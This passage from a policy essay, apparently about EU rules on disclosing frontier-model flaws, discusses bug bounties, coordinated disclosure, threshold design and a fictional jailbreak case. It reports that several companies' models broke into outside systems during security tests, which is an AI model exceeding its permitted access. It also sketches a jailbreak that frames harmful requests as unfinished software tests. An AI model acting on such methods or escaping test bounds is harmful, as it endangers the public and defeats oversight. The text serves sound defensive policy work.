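- do not deliberately access or misuse confidential user data unlawfully, and collect as little as possible if they come across any;
- do not deliberately use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the signatory's published disclosure procedure.

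The signatory can delay publication beyond the usual limit of 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

This protection is strong for the people it covers, but it doesn't clearly cover a researcher who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary paid account and was never selected as an evaluator. That researcher depends on the company's own promises. Piao and colleagues found such promises in two-thirds of the policies that mention AI and 18 per cent of those that don't. The Code also can't stop a public prosecutor, or a company that hasn't signed it, from taking legal action.

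Participants in Anthropic's bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. If a participant also counts as an independent evaluator under the Code, the agreement is hard to reconcile with the limit of 30 business days. Anthropic could answer that the bounty is a separate, voluntary programme. The AI Office should settle this, because otherwise a company could offer testers a choice between being paid and being free to publish.

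### Why one company's channel is not enough

A flaw in one model often affects others. Longpre and colleagues cite research from 2023 on attacks that transfer between models. An attacker can work out a string of text on a model that anyone can download, then try it on a commercial one. The team found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so a tester has to inform each company separately. If the tester tells only one, the others may stay exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

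The summer's incidents included a case of this kind, though the fault lay in a test environment and not in the models. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside systems during tests run by the security company Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed all the breaches to the same issue and had told the developers in late July. The four companies announced the breaches separately over seven weeks, with Google last. News reports had presented them as separate breakouts by different companies' models, although Irregular's role in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta tests had been public since August.

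Some developers share flaws privately. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. This probably helps, but Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not members, and neither outside researchers nor the AI Office can see what the members share.

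The prototype, FLARE-AI, is designed to let testers notify everyone concerned with a single report. Testers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which they must not send because possessing it can be a crime. The form then shows only the relevant questions, of which six are compulsory. Testers can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for the AI Office, and there are no figures yet on whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

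### Choices in designing a review

A common reporting form gets information about a flaw to the right people but doesn't oblige them to reassess anything. For a flaw to trigger a review, the rules would have to settle several other points, and most existing proposals cover only one or two of them.

The hardest part of these proposals is setting the threshold for which flaws to report. Under the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* it adopted in August 2026, the non-profit evaluator Transluce gives developers advance notice of a flaw if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon give attackers meaningful help and has a feasible technical fix. Universal jailbreaks usually qualify. Transluce decides case by case on behavioural flaws such as deception, manipulation and sycophancy.

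The condition that a fix be possible makes sense for advance notice, since there is little point in keeping quiet while a company works on a repair it can't make. It would be a bad condition for a review, because a serious flaw that nobody can fix is a stronger reason to reconsider the model than one that a new filter will block. Transluce also counts manipulation among the behavioural flaws, so a threshold copied from its policy would miss much of that risk, one of the four in the Code.

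A minimum success rate has similar problems. OpenAI's bounty accepts an agent hijack only if it works at least half the time. But a jailbreak that works 5 per cent of the time is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 45 attempts is about 90 per cent (1 − 0.95^45). It would be better to judge a flaw's severity by the harm it could cause, and to require the tester to state its success rate and how to reproduce it.

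*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests a way to make that judgement less arbitrary. Developers would keep a list of the assumptions behind their risk estimates, with the evidence for each, and update the estimates when new information invalidates an assumption. For example, if a provider had assumed that jailbreaking its model takes an expert a month, it would need to update its estimate after the discovery of a method that takes a novice ten minutes.

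Under the bounty programmes, the developer checks the reports. It knows the model best but has an interest in finding the flaw minor. Longpre and colleagues want closer links with the bodies that coordinate software disclosures, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. A coordinator could reproduce the flaw and test other companies' models for it. For biological flaws, it would need specialists and secure facilities, so the AI Office or a government testing institute may be a better choice.

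Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer about a flaw, a longer limit than the Code's 30 business days, or six weeks. Both limits apply to publication, not to finishing a reassessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause. A brief early notice followed by a fuller report, as EU law already requires for attacks on software, would largely address this concern.

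Transluce may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw, and FLARE-AI can suggest recipients automatically. The Code is weaker on shared flaws because its examples of grounds for reopening an assessment include incidents and near misses involving similar models, but not flaws found in them.

The Code lists possible interim limits, such as restricting access to vetted users, but lets the provider decide whether to apply them before the facts are clear. A presumption in favour of temporary limits for severe, confirmed flaws would bring the regulation of AI closer to that of medicines.

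Transluce may withhold some of its attack strings from the developer, then use them to test whether a repair also stops attacks the developer has not seen.

Transluce also leaves out dangerous details when it publishes, especially for open-weight models, whose existing copies nobody can reliably patch. Officials could still publish a record of the review that names the affected models, the dates and the outcome without explaining the attack. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, includes published official records of how AI incidents were handled among its indicators.

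### One flaw, three providers

Three fictional companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have models in the stricter tier. Alder, a large company, and Birch, a small one, have signed the Code. Cedar publishes its model's weights and hasn't signed. A researcher with an ordinary account finds that Alder's model will write working attack code if the request looks like a half-finished software test. She tries 200 harmful requests in this format and 90 (45 per cent) succeed, compared with 4 (2 per cent) in plain language.

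She files one report with a coordinator, which confirms the result and tries the method on Birch's and Cedar's models. It works for 24 requests on Birch's (12 per cent) and 150 on Cedar's (75 per cent). The coordinator tells all three companies on the same day. The timing matters because the Code's publication limit runs separately for each signatory from the day it learns of the findings. If Birch heard two weeks after Alder, publication at the end of Alder's period would give Birch two weeks less to make repairs.

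The coordinator gives the companies 150 of the requests and keeps 50. After Alder's first repair, only 2 of the 150 shared requests still work, but 10 of the 50 withheld requests do, because the filter has learned the examples rather than the method. After a second repair, 1 of the 50 works. The sample is so small that the true success rate could still be close to 10 per cent, so the coordinator should write new requests before it calls the flaw fixed.

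Birch argues that 12 per cent is within its safety margin. It may be right, but it has to record its reasons in writing so the AI Office can read them later. Cedar can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so the coordinator discloses that the flaw exists but keeps the exact format secret.

| Step (calendar days) | What EU law supports now | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
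| Day 0: the researcher files a report | The Code lists reporting channels as an example and protects selected evaluators | The Code, to require a channel for model flaws and protect all good-faith testers |
| Day 5: the coordinator tells the three companies and the AI Office | No duty to share a flaw that has caused no serious incident | An endorsement by the AI Office, and the Code for a duty to notify |
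| Day 7: temporary limits | Signatories must act if risks are unacceptable; Cedar has a general duty to mitigate | Guidance on what to do while the facts are uncertain |
| Day 15: a written decision on whether to reassess | Measure 7.6 requires signatories to reassess if the flaw is material | Guidance on recording a refusal |
| Day 40: an independent test of the repair | Signatories must keep safeguards adequate, but no outsider has to confirm a particular repair | The Code |
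| Day 50: the reassessment is complete | A "reasonable" time for signatories; no date for Cedar | Guidance for signatories; the Act to bind Cedar to a deadline |
| Day 65: publication | Selected evaluators can publish after 30 business days | The Code, for a public record of the outcome |

The AI Office could start on the second row without changing the Code. When signatories look for systemic risks beyond the four fixed ones, Measure 2.1 already requires them to take account of relevant information from the Office, the Scientific Panel or other initiatives that the Office endorses for this purpose. The Code's example is the international network of AI safety institutes, but a flaw coordinator could also qualify. An endorsement wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to reopen an assessment, but it would make it much harder for Alder or Birch to claim later that it had no reasonable grounds to do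 so.

Cedar is the difficult case because it has never agreed to a fixed deadline for responding to flaws. Guidance on Article 55 could explain that assessing and mitigating risks includes responding to a confirmed flaw, and the Commission could enforce the article on that basis. But guidance can't impose a deadline on a company that hasn't agreed to one. The EU would have to amend the Act to do that, or to give a researcher the right to complain if Cedar ignores her.

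### Too many reports

Companies fear that a broad duty would bring them too many poor reports, which AI tools make easy to produce. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study in which the company Echo had three models search open-source software for security flaws. Of the models' 446 findings, 121 remained as potential issues after Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and findings in code that an attacker couldn't reach. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that broad definitions of incidents make useful reports harder to find, and that near misses should be left to voluntary sharing.

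The study covered software, where it is usually easier to tell whether a bug is real, so the proportion of useless reports about model behaviour could well be higher. This is a good reason to have a coordinator screen reports before the reports trigger a review, but a weaker reason to rely on voluntary sharing, which leaves out companies that don't take part.

Echo's results also show that the coordinator can't screen reports by accepting only flaws that several AI tools find independently. All three models agreed on just one of the 121 issues, and 100 came from a single model. A rule requiring agreement would therefore discard most of the issues, possibly including serious ones. The coordinator has to reproduce the flaws instead, which takes staff and money.

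### Helping attackers

A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and designed FLARE-AI not to store reports. A coordinator that tests repairs has to store some reports, so it would need security comparable to the companies' own.

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how maintainers, researchers and security companies spent two months dealing with critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. One security firm, Calif, found a flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another, Wiz, found it independently, so attackers could have found it too. The group prepared protections before it published anything, as the coordinator in the example tries to do. But PHP's maintainers can issue one repair for everyone, whereas Alder, Birch and Cedar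 each have to make their own.

Coordinated disclosure works least well for Cedar's model, because publication may help attackers for as long as people run the old copies. In this case, it seems right to withhold the attack method indefinitely but tell the companies that host the model enough to protect themselves.

### The cost to small companies

Birch has fewer people than Alder to test repairs and write reports. The Code already lets small and mid-sized signatories give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help giving evaluators access. Longpre and colleagues warn that machine-readable reports may favour large organisations, which can afford to integrate them into their systems.

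A coordinator could reduce this disadvantage by giving Birch details of a confirmed flaw and a set of tests that Birch would otherwise have to produce itself. Exempting small companies from the review would be a mistake, because attackers would move to the unrepaired models. Longer deadlines are easier to justify for the paperwork than for the repair.

### Reasons not to look

As with incidents, a company has a reason to test less if every flaw it finds leads to more work and perhaps a fine. The Frontier Model Forum similarly expects that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The Code already creates this disincentive to some extent, because a member that learns through the Forum of a jailbreak that also works on its own model may then have reasonable grounds to reopen its assessment.

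Outsiders will keep finding flaws whether or not the company looks for them. The Act's testing requirement also helps uncover flaws, but a company that fears the results can make its tests shallow.

The rules should treat a company that finds and reports its own flaw better than one that waits for someone else to find it. The Code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office could propose extending this to reports of flaws. The Commission could also state that it will count prompt reporting in a company's favour when it sets a fine. It should not promise complete immunity, since a company could then report a dangerous flaw, leave it unrepaired and face no penalty.
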